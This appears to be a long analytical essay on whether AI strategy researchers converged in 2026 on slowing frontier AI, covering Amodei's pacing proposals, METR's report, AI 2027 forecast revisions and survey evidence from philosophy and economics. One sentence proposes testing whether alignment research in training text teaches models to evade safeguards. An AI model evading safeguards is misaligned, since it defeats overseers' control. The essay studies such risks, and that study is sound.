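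Others objected to Amodei's part in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself.

On 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic of rapid self-improvement wrote that the report "is missing too much".

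Amodei's (2026) principles for legislation, published on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited Reuters' point that 14 days is far shorter than the period Amodei wants in law.

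Critics then attacked the plan from both sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

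### Has the field converged on slowing AI?

We can't tell from the record of 2026 whether consensus has grown among researchers. The people who made news were mostly executives and politicians, whereas Muehlhauser had described experienced people in one part of AI governance. Comparing these groups repeats the new-entrants mistake on a large scale, and could lead us to infer either agreement or disagreement wrongly. Neither Altman's support nor Zuckerberg's opposition is evidence of whether those researchers now agree.

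Some researchers have clearly become more alarmed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions that also includes many sceptics, reports that Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) urged an industry-wide pause. But Mother Jones describes the groups most worried about extinction as a small world, and says most people in it still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

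Many of the November changes of mind also share one source, METR's report, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest single influence on their new forecast. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the true figure is near 1.3, everyone who relied on the report has made the same mistake, and outsiders can't check because the evidence is missing. A better test of consensus would ask the people Muehlhauser talked to one question, such as whether an extra year before AI can fully automate AI research would make a catastrophe less likely. Their answers would still not show whether agreement has grown since 2021, because he published no count of their views then.

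Recommendations have come closer on some measures. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Altman promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators, and OpenAI has since allowed at least some form of them. The *AI 2027* team also supports outside evaluators. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) backs mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, agrees that government should be able to block dangerous models, and is excited about waiting periods. Someone who counted proposals would find very high agreement.

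Amodei and Lifland's team disagree about pausing AI development, the measure with the most at stake. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's team thinks it is best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, the team would favor resuming as slowly as possible without losing to it.

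The team's model also suggests that the agreed measures would cause little delay. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, generously assumed to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept to it throughout, would postpone these by about two and four weeks respectively. Its six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These are uncertain medians from one model, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If that means at least three years, a two-month delay is at most about 6% of what is needed.

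None of this advice is old enough to be called stable. Amodei's two essays are eleven weeks apart. The advice also hasn't been tested by a situation in which its supporters had to give something up to follow it, though one may come soon. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has said it will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Google has released four models since mid-October. Slogans can also hide agreement on action. Zuckerberg rejected the call for a common slowdown while citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security, and Trump signed the voluntary accord on outside auditors the same month he promised never to stifle AI.

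The best case for calling the events of 2026 progress is that the disagreements have become better posed. In 2021 the question was whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. Amodei and Lifland now agree that slower is safer but disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping.

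American companies can slow down alone without falling behind China only if alignment takes no longer than the United States' lead. Amodei, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so even his own extra year or two would use it up unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. He does propose talks with China and supports the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. Because the second essay seldom mentions international agreement, Lifland infers that Amodei thinks the risk can become very small without it, but concedes that Amodei never says so explicitly. Lifland and Amodei may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

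They also disagree about how to slow down. Lifland's team wants to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, while Amodei is more willing to stop a model at set levels of ability until its developer has shown it is safe enough. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes this as checkpoints in place of an open-ended pause. Even if everyone agreed on the pace, Karpf's question of who should set it would remain. So there may be more disagreements than in 2021, but several are narrow enough to study. Neither side has yet said what finding about alignment would change its estimate of T, and Amodei has given no figure for a "very small" risk.

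The change in vocabulary is the easiest cause to document. Much of the debate that was once about a "pause" is now about "pacing", and people want different things from pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports it as a way to go faster, reasoning that slow AI is smooth AI and smooth AI is fast AI. Lifland's team writes about how to pace the American frontier and wants a pause first. Amodei wants neither a pause nor full speed.

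The change from "pause" to "pacing" has still been useful, because it leads people to ask how much to slow down and by what means, not just whether to stop. Amodei similarly treats recursive self-improvement as a range, from AI that writes code for filtering data up to AI that builds its successor with no human involved, so that a law can draw a line somewhere between. OpenAI has proposed measuring pace by how well its untuned models predict text. This would help to show whether pacing means anything if companies said in advance which reading would make them slow down.

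### The changing dates of the *AI 2027* authors

The *AI 2027* authors have often changed their forecasts, in public and with reasons, so they are an easy target for a charge of churn. They moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Much of the confusion comes from their use of several milestones:

- An automated coder is AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
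- A superhuman AI researcher is the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, which is what the authors mean by AGI.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
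| Late 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's date in the last column is three years earlier at the start of 2026 than in late 2025 only because he had named an easier milestone. A reader who took both dates to be for the same milestone would wrongly conclude that he had moved his forecast. Lifland described a less obvious case in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. He had first forecast a "superhuman coder" for 2030 and later an automated coder for 2032. The second milestone is easier, so his view had shifted later by more than two years.

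The title of *AI 2027* caused a larger error. In January 2026 the Japanese technology editor 一色 wrote in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the forecast had slipped by about four years, from 2027 to 2031. The authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, though they thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report, was headlined with the claim that the end would come later, but it included Kokotajlo's reply that the team's estimates had been later than 2027 from the start and were now a little later still. By Lifland's account, the medians moved one to three years later while the most likely year hardly changed. Journalists also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, because the model's front page at first showed results for Lifland's settings.

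Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then moved their dates the other way in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), bringing the automated coder forward by about a year and a half. They now estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four or four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also kept the milestone the same but lowered his estimate of what it requires, from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at that rate. At a steady doubling time of four months, a threefold increase in task length takes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, so this change alone could explain about a third of his shift.

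In the same month, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) told business readers that the authors had pushed AGI back to between 2029 and 2032. It relied on their February self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

By November, after METR's report, all the team's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

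These revisions added some knowledge. Critics had found faults in the first timelines model, and Lifland says the team changed it as a result. But even the most aggressive forecast from the August version gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the team inferred from METR's report in November. The team published possible reasons for the error but could not settle on one.

The team's recommendations did not change in step with its forecast dates. The April update moved the dates by a year and a half but made no new recommendations. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly shorter, but the team had just published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for an international slowdown. When the dates jumped in November, the team asked for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement,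 and linked to the same proposal. The team had set out that goal three months earlier, and the new forecast made it more urgent.

It is harder to say what they would have advised in late 2025, when their dates were latest. They published only the joint list in Asterisk then, which left out anything their opponents would not sign. One clue is Lifland's account of writing *AI 2027*. He and his co-authors tried for some time to write an ending in which humanity had more than two or three months to solve alignment and things went well, but they could not make the politics realistic. They apparently wanted a longer slowdown even then, but had no plan for getting one.

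## Which kind of convergence AI strategy can hope for

Researchers converge more easily when they soon find out whether they were right, when their subject doesn't change while they study it, and when they agree on what counts as evidence. If they also give advice, wanting the same outcomes helps. AI macrostrategists only partly meet each of these conditions.

### Conditions for convergence

Feedback is quick on some narrow questions. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel learned within months that they had probably underestimated the length of task AI could complete. On whether AI will cause a catastrophe, the only conclusive result would come too late to be useful, and quiet years teach people little. Take someone who gives equal odds to two theories. On the worrying theory, AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years, and on the reassuring theory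 the chance is 0.1%. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, her probability for the worrying theory falls from 50% only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 44%.

If governments had meanwhile adopted a measure that would halve the risk if the worrying theory is true, she would end at 47%, because successful precautions make it harder to learn whether they were needed.

AI also changes while people study it. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, that length grows about 23-fold during an 18-month study (4.5 doublings). Findings about the older systems may still be true of the new ones, but someone has to check. Warnings can also change the risks they describe, so a warning that people heed may later look mistaken. Three concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered their risk estimates because policymakers and the public had begun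 to respond to AI.

The same project showed that the two sides shared few standards of evidence, since the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. Smaller groups have more standards in common. Ross argues in *Are Philosophers Absurd?* that philosophers who share enough assumptions and methods can reasonably rely on one another's results without checking each one. One of the paper's examples is effective altruists, who often agree on using decision theory to find the interventions that do the most good, counting everyone impartially.

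People who share values can still disagree about strategy if they disagree about facts. Muehlhauser's colleagues all gave great weight to the long-term future but could not agree on whether faster AI progress would be safer. In a wider group, differing values could prevent agreement on strategy even if everyone accepted the same facts. For example, two people may both believe that delaying AI by a year would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, yet one opposes the delay because some people alive today would die waiting for better medicines, while the other supports it for the sake of future generations.

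### AI strategy as a "wicked problem"

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, thought that disagreements like this make social planning different from science and engineering. A chemist analyzing a compound has a clear task and can tell when she has finished. Rittel and Webber called such problems tame, and called social planning problems wicked, meaning tricky rather than evil. They wrote that in a pluralistic society no public good is beyond dispute, and that it makes no sense to talk about an optimal solution without first imposing severe qualifications. Most of the ten features of wicked problems they listed apply to AI macrostrategy.

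| Feature of a wicked problem | Does it apply to AI macrostrategy? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can state the problem completely before trying to solve it | Yes. Some people think the problem is AI with the wrong goals, others rivalry between states |
| Nothing shows that the work is finished | Yes. A safe model doesn't prove that its successor will be safe |
| Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Yes for policies, no for forecasts |
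| No test shows immediately or finally whether a solution worked | Yes for preventing a catastrophe, less so for narrower goals such as finding a model's dangerous abilities before its release |
| Every attempt has lasting effects, so planners can't experiment freely | Partly. A law can expire, but a company can't take back a model that anyone can download |
| Nobody can list every possible solution | Yes. Rethink Priorities asked about 53 goals, and others could add more |
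| Each problem is essentially unique | Mostly. Nuclear weapons and electricity are only partial precedents |
| Each problem is a symptom of another | Yes. Hasty testing may be a symptom of competition between companies |
| The explanation people choose decides which solution they favour | Yes. Someone who blames competition wants common rules, and someone who blames ignorance wants research |
| Planners have no right to be wrong, because others suffer the consequences | Yes for officials and companies. Forecasters can publish a mistake and learn from it |

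The features fit decisions about AI better than they fit the predictions behind those decisions. There is a true answer to whether a year's delay would make a catastrophe less likely, even if nobody can find it in time. But whether the delay would be worth its downsides also depends on what people value. Researchers can therefore hope to agree on a policy's effects even when they will never agree on whether to adopt it.

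### Evidence from philosophy and economics

Philosophers' questions change less over time than those of almost any other field, yet their answers have hardly converged. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a 2020 survey that repeated the 30 questions they had asked in 2009. For 29 of the questions, they compared the 2009 answers with those from 100 similar departments, where 27% of philosophers completed the survey. Chalmers measures convergence by the change in agreement on whichever answer leads at the end of the period. By that measure, agreement rose on 13 questions and fell on 16.

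This makes philosophers look slightly more divided than they had become. The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers, and the comparison counted only people who chose exactly one. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for this by calculating a "swing", the change in an answer's share minus the average change across all the answers. For example, support for classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8%, while support for non-classical logic rose from 15.4% to 17.0%. The average share of the two answers fell by 5.1 points, so the swing against classical logic was 11.8 − 5.1 = 6.7 points. On the 29 questions, the leading answer of 2020 had gained on 15 and lost on 14, and the average gain was about 0.4 points in eleven years.

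Individual philosophers also seldom changed their minds. Among those who answered both surveys, most swings were under 2 points, and some went in the opposite direction from the departments' swings. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of the difference to younger philosophers who had not taken part in 2009. A field's views can change because new people replace old ones, even if nobody is persuaded.

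Economists are closer to AI macrostrategists, because they advise on policy. The University of Chicago's business school runs the IGM panel, which regularly asks about 40 economists from seven leading departments whether they agree with a statement on a current question. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed the answers to 80 of these statements. Only 6% of answers went against the consensus, and on 32 statements none did. They also looked for rival camps and found none. Economists from the same university, doctoral programme or generation were no more likely to agree with each other than with anyone else.

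The 6% figure depends on a lenient definition, because Gordon and Dahl did not count "uncertain" as disagreement. For example, 41% of answers were uncertain and 54% opposed on the statement that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth in 2012 by at least 1%. They counted this as consensus because nobody agreed with the statement. If every departure from the most common answer counts as disagreement, the figure rises to 30%. Under either definition, a field whose members were all uncertain about everything would be in perfect consensus.

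The most useful finding for AI macrostrategy is that the panel of economists agreed more on questions with more published research. The share of members who were uncertain was about 25 percentage points lower on questions with a large literature than on questions with none, and the share who dissented was about 8 points lower. On questions with only a few publications, the shares were about 5 and 3 points lower. The panel was most divided over whether fracking for natural gas would significantly increase American exports of goods, with members split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and being unsure. That question did not obviously divide the political parties, but little research existed on it. Most questions in AI macrostrategy have as little research behind them, or less.

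More research may not have caused the agreement, though. Economists probably write more about questions that data can settle, and Gordon and Dahl judged the size of each literature themselves. The panel's members may also have shared values from the start. Gordon and Dahl describe them as having different political persuasions, but in Bet On It's *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that there is no public data on members' politics and that they seem to lean heavily Democratic. Statements that raised questions about who gains and who loses drew hardly any more dissent than others, which could mean that values matter little to economists' answers or that the panel's members had similar values.

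### Consensus once the evidence arrives

Gordon and Dahl write that economists like to think that disagreement in their field is natural while a literature is young, and that consensus emerges as evidence accumulates. An AI macrostrategist who takes this view of their own field would tell colleagues to keep gathering evidence and not to worry much about today's disputes.

That is good advice when the evidence can arrive before the decision. For example, researchers can train models with and without alignment research in their training text to find out whether it teaches them to evade safeguards. It is bad advice on whether the world needs a long slowdown, because a government that waits for experts to agree has in effect decided against one in the meantime.

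Even the hard sciences lack consensus on their biggest questions. Olson points out in *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* that biologists have no generally accepted account of how life began and physicists have not reconciled Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. Physicists agree on a great deal else, including the success of Einstein's theory. AI macrostrategists could similarly come to agree on many smaller questions, such as how well companies can isolate their AI agents, while still disagreeing about the probability of catastrophe.

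### Robust advice now

Others think the field should improve decisions first and settle its theories later, if at all. Lempert wanted better decisions rather than better predictions, and Watney prefers measures that would help in many futures. This approach suits a field that must give advice early, because researchers don't have to agree on their reasons first.

The drawback is what a government gives up by taking only advice that everyone accepts. Suppose that outside audits would be worth 2 units if the worriers are right and 1 if the sceptics are, while a three-year pause would be worth +50 or −20. Only the audits are good on both views. But a minister who gives the worriers a 40% chance of being right should expect

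The audits give (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 1) = 1.4 units, and the pause gives (0.4 × 50) − (0.6 × 20) = 8 units.

If she rejects the pause because it is not robust, she loses most of the expected value. She might still be right to reject it, for example if she cares more about avoiding the loss of 20 than about the average outcome. That is a judgment about values, and researchers can't make it for her by looking for advice that suits everybody. Robust advice is a sensible first aim for a field under time pressure, but it will seldom settle the decisions with the most at stake.

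### Better questions

People who want better questions can appeal to Olson's broader account of progress, in which researchers also advance when they understand a concept better, learn where to investigate next and find out which ideas no longer work, whether or not one theory wins. Olson's example is the dispute between the political philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick, who disagreed about the just distribution of wealth but both supported liberal democracy. Amodei and Lifland similarly disagree about a pause but both want slower AI progress.

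A field can make this kind of progress before events settle anything, but Ross doubts that it is enough. Ross previously counted asking new questions and gathering evidence as partial progress, but now thinks this is little comfort if the discipline will never reach an answer.

The comparison is less troubling for AI macrostrategy than for philosophy, because funders and governments can use a better question to direct research and plan responses before anyone has answered it.

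### The case against wanting convergence

Some philosophers deny that their field should aim to converge at all. *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (Helton 2022) challenges the common assumption that ideal progress in philosophy would bring significant agreement on its central questions, which Helton calls the "pro-convergence thesis". She imagines two very large communities of philosophers that last for centuries. In one, nearly everyone agrees about what people can know and how they should live, and argues only over details. In the other, no agreement on such questions lasts long. Helton finds the agreeing community suspect, even if its members are open-minded and nobody forced them to agree. She thinks the divided community might be ideal.

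Helton argues that this reaction must have one of two explanations. Either it is correct, and convergence would be a sign that something had gone wrong, or present philosophical methods are so crude that nobody can imagine them leading a good community to agree. She asks philosophers who do not share the reaction to explain why it is so hard to picture good arguments bringing millions of philosophers to a lasting agreement.

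Her argument applies only weakly to AI macrostrategy. She takes no position on science, and many questions in macrostrategy are, like scientific ones, about cause and effect. She also accepts that a small group can converge through compelling arguments without being defective, and the field is small. But her other explanation, that philosophy's methods may be crude, is a fair warning. If macrostrategy's methods are equally crude, an early consensus is more likely to come from shared background than from good reasons.

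Whether lasting disagreement counts against a field depends on what progress is. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton's *Thinking about Progress* adapts four accounts of scientific progress to philosophy, on which a field progresses by getting closer to the truth, solving problems, gaining knowledge or gaining understanding. Disagreement counts most against a field if progress means gaining knowledge, because someone who learns that many equally competent and well-informed colleagues disagree with her may no longer be justified in her belief, even if it is true. If progress doesn't require justified belief, disagreement may not matter. The paper also describes a reply from the philosopher Herman Cappelen, who compares philosophers to a group searching a haystack for a gold coin, where the group has found the coin once any member finds it.

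Cappelen's reply won't help a government. If ten advisers give a minister different answers and nine are wrong, the minister still has to find out which one is right. Ross's view has the same problem. Ross thinks that a research community with reliable methods can know the answer to a big question while the rest of the discipline disagrees, but accepts that most such communities are probably wrong. Ross's consolation for their members is that their work may help others get it right, but that is little comfort to a minister who has followed the wrong community.

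The case for divided effort is better. In 1990, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher used a simple model to show that a scientific community may do best when some of its members work on the less promising approach. Here is an invented example. Ten researchers want to solve a problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable and approach B a 30% chance, and they can't both be. Each researcher on a workable approach has a 30% chance of solving the problem. If all ten choose A, the chance that someone solves it is

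0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 58%.

If six choose A and four choose B, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 76%.

Kitcher noticed that ambition can produce some of this division. If everyone on the successful approach shares the credit equally, a researcher may do better by joining the less crowded approach. In this example, eight researchers would end up on A and two on B, and the chance of a solution would be 72%.

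The ten researchers can divide their effort between A and B without disagreeing about anything, even if they all believe that A is twice as likely to work. People in a field can therefore aim for both consensus on the probabilities and variety in their projects.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, used computer simulations to show how a community can agree too soon. Suppose an established treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows that yet. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment cures four or fewer about 17% of the time. If all doctors see that one trial and abandon the new treatment, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If three groups run separate trials, and each looks only at its own results, the chance that all three abandon it is less than 0.5%. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who shared fewer results took longer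 to agree but were more often right. AI macrostrategists who rely on the same few reports, such as METR's of November 2026, risk agreeing too soon.

Both models assume that someone will eventually see which approach worked. That assumption is reasonable for much alignment research and many grants, so funders should back several approaches even if most researchers prefer one. It is less reasonable for preventing a catastrophe. The case for dividing effort also doesn't apply when one decision binds everyone, because a government can't both license a model and ban it. And if each AI company acts on its own theory of what is safe, the least careful company decides how much risk everyone else faces.

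### Keeping track of convergence

A panel that answers the same questions every year could track consensus. Its organisers could copy the IGM panel, whose members usually see a draft of each statement so that they can point out vague wording. Members of that panel also rate their confidence in their answers from 1 to 10. The organisers should report uncertain answers separately, so that shared ignorance doesn't look like agreement. They should also keep the same members where possible. If 20 of 40 members favour a slowdown one year and 24 of the same 40 do the next, at least four must have changed their answers. In two fresh samples of 40, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

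The order of the questions should stay the same too. Bourget and Chalmers asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a bridge to stop it. Among those who gave a definite answer, support for diverting the trolley differed by about 12 points depending on which question came first. The choice of panel matters more. In the same survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Nobody knows how much of that gap exists because believers chose the subject. An AI panel should therefore report the answers of people who work on catastrophic risk separately from everyone else's.

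Members could also predict one another's answers. The philosophy index PhilPapers tried this in 2009, when 727 people forecast the results of its first survey. If AI macrostrategists expected 80% of their colleagues to support a measure and only 45% did, they would learn that they had misjudged their own field. Such a test might have helped to settle Muehlhauser's disagreement with his reader about how much consensus already existed. It works best the first time, because people who have seen the results can repeat them, which is why PhilPapers dropped it in 2020.

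Polls can still lead researchers to the wrong questions. The Point's *where the light is better*, an essay on the 2020 survey, opens with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because he can see better there. Similarly, researchers can more easily use a questionnaire to collect dates for human-level AI than plans for an international slowdown.

For recommendations, the field would need a dated record of who advised what and under which conditions. Suppose the record lists 20 recommendations, and two years later the people who made them have reversed eight, six of them after something happened that the original entry gave as a reason to reverse. Then 60% of the recommended actions still stand, but 90% of the rules do, and only the other two reversals need further explanation. If Amodei had made an entry in 2023, outsiders could now check whether his rule had always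 been to slow down when the time would be useful. Each condition should be something an outsider can observe.

A register of cruxes could track whether disagreements are becoming better posed. Researchers would record forecasts like those the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2023, and later compare them with how far they actually changed their minds. For example, someone who thinks a claim is 20% likely might give an event a 25% chance and expect to move to 35% if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. If it happens and she moves only to 23%, she has moved three of the 15 points she predicted. She may have a good reason, which she should add to the register. But if most people move much less than they expected, the event was not a real crux for them. The institute could start by asking its 22 participants from 2023 for new forecasts as each question resolves.

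Finally, a public glossary with dated definitions would help people distinguish changes in terminology from changes in belief. Anyone could still propose a better definition, but it would need a new name, and in the year of the change the panel would answer questions using both the old and new definitions.
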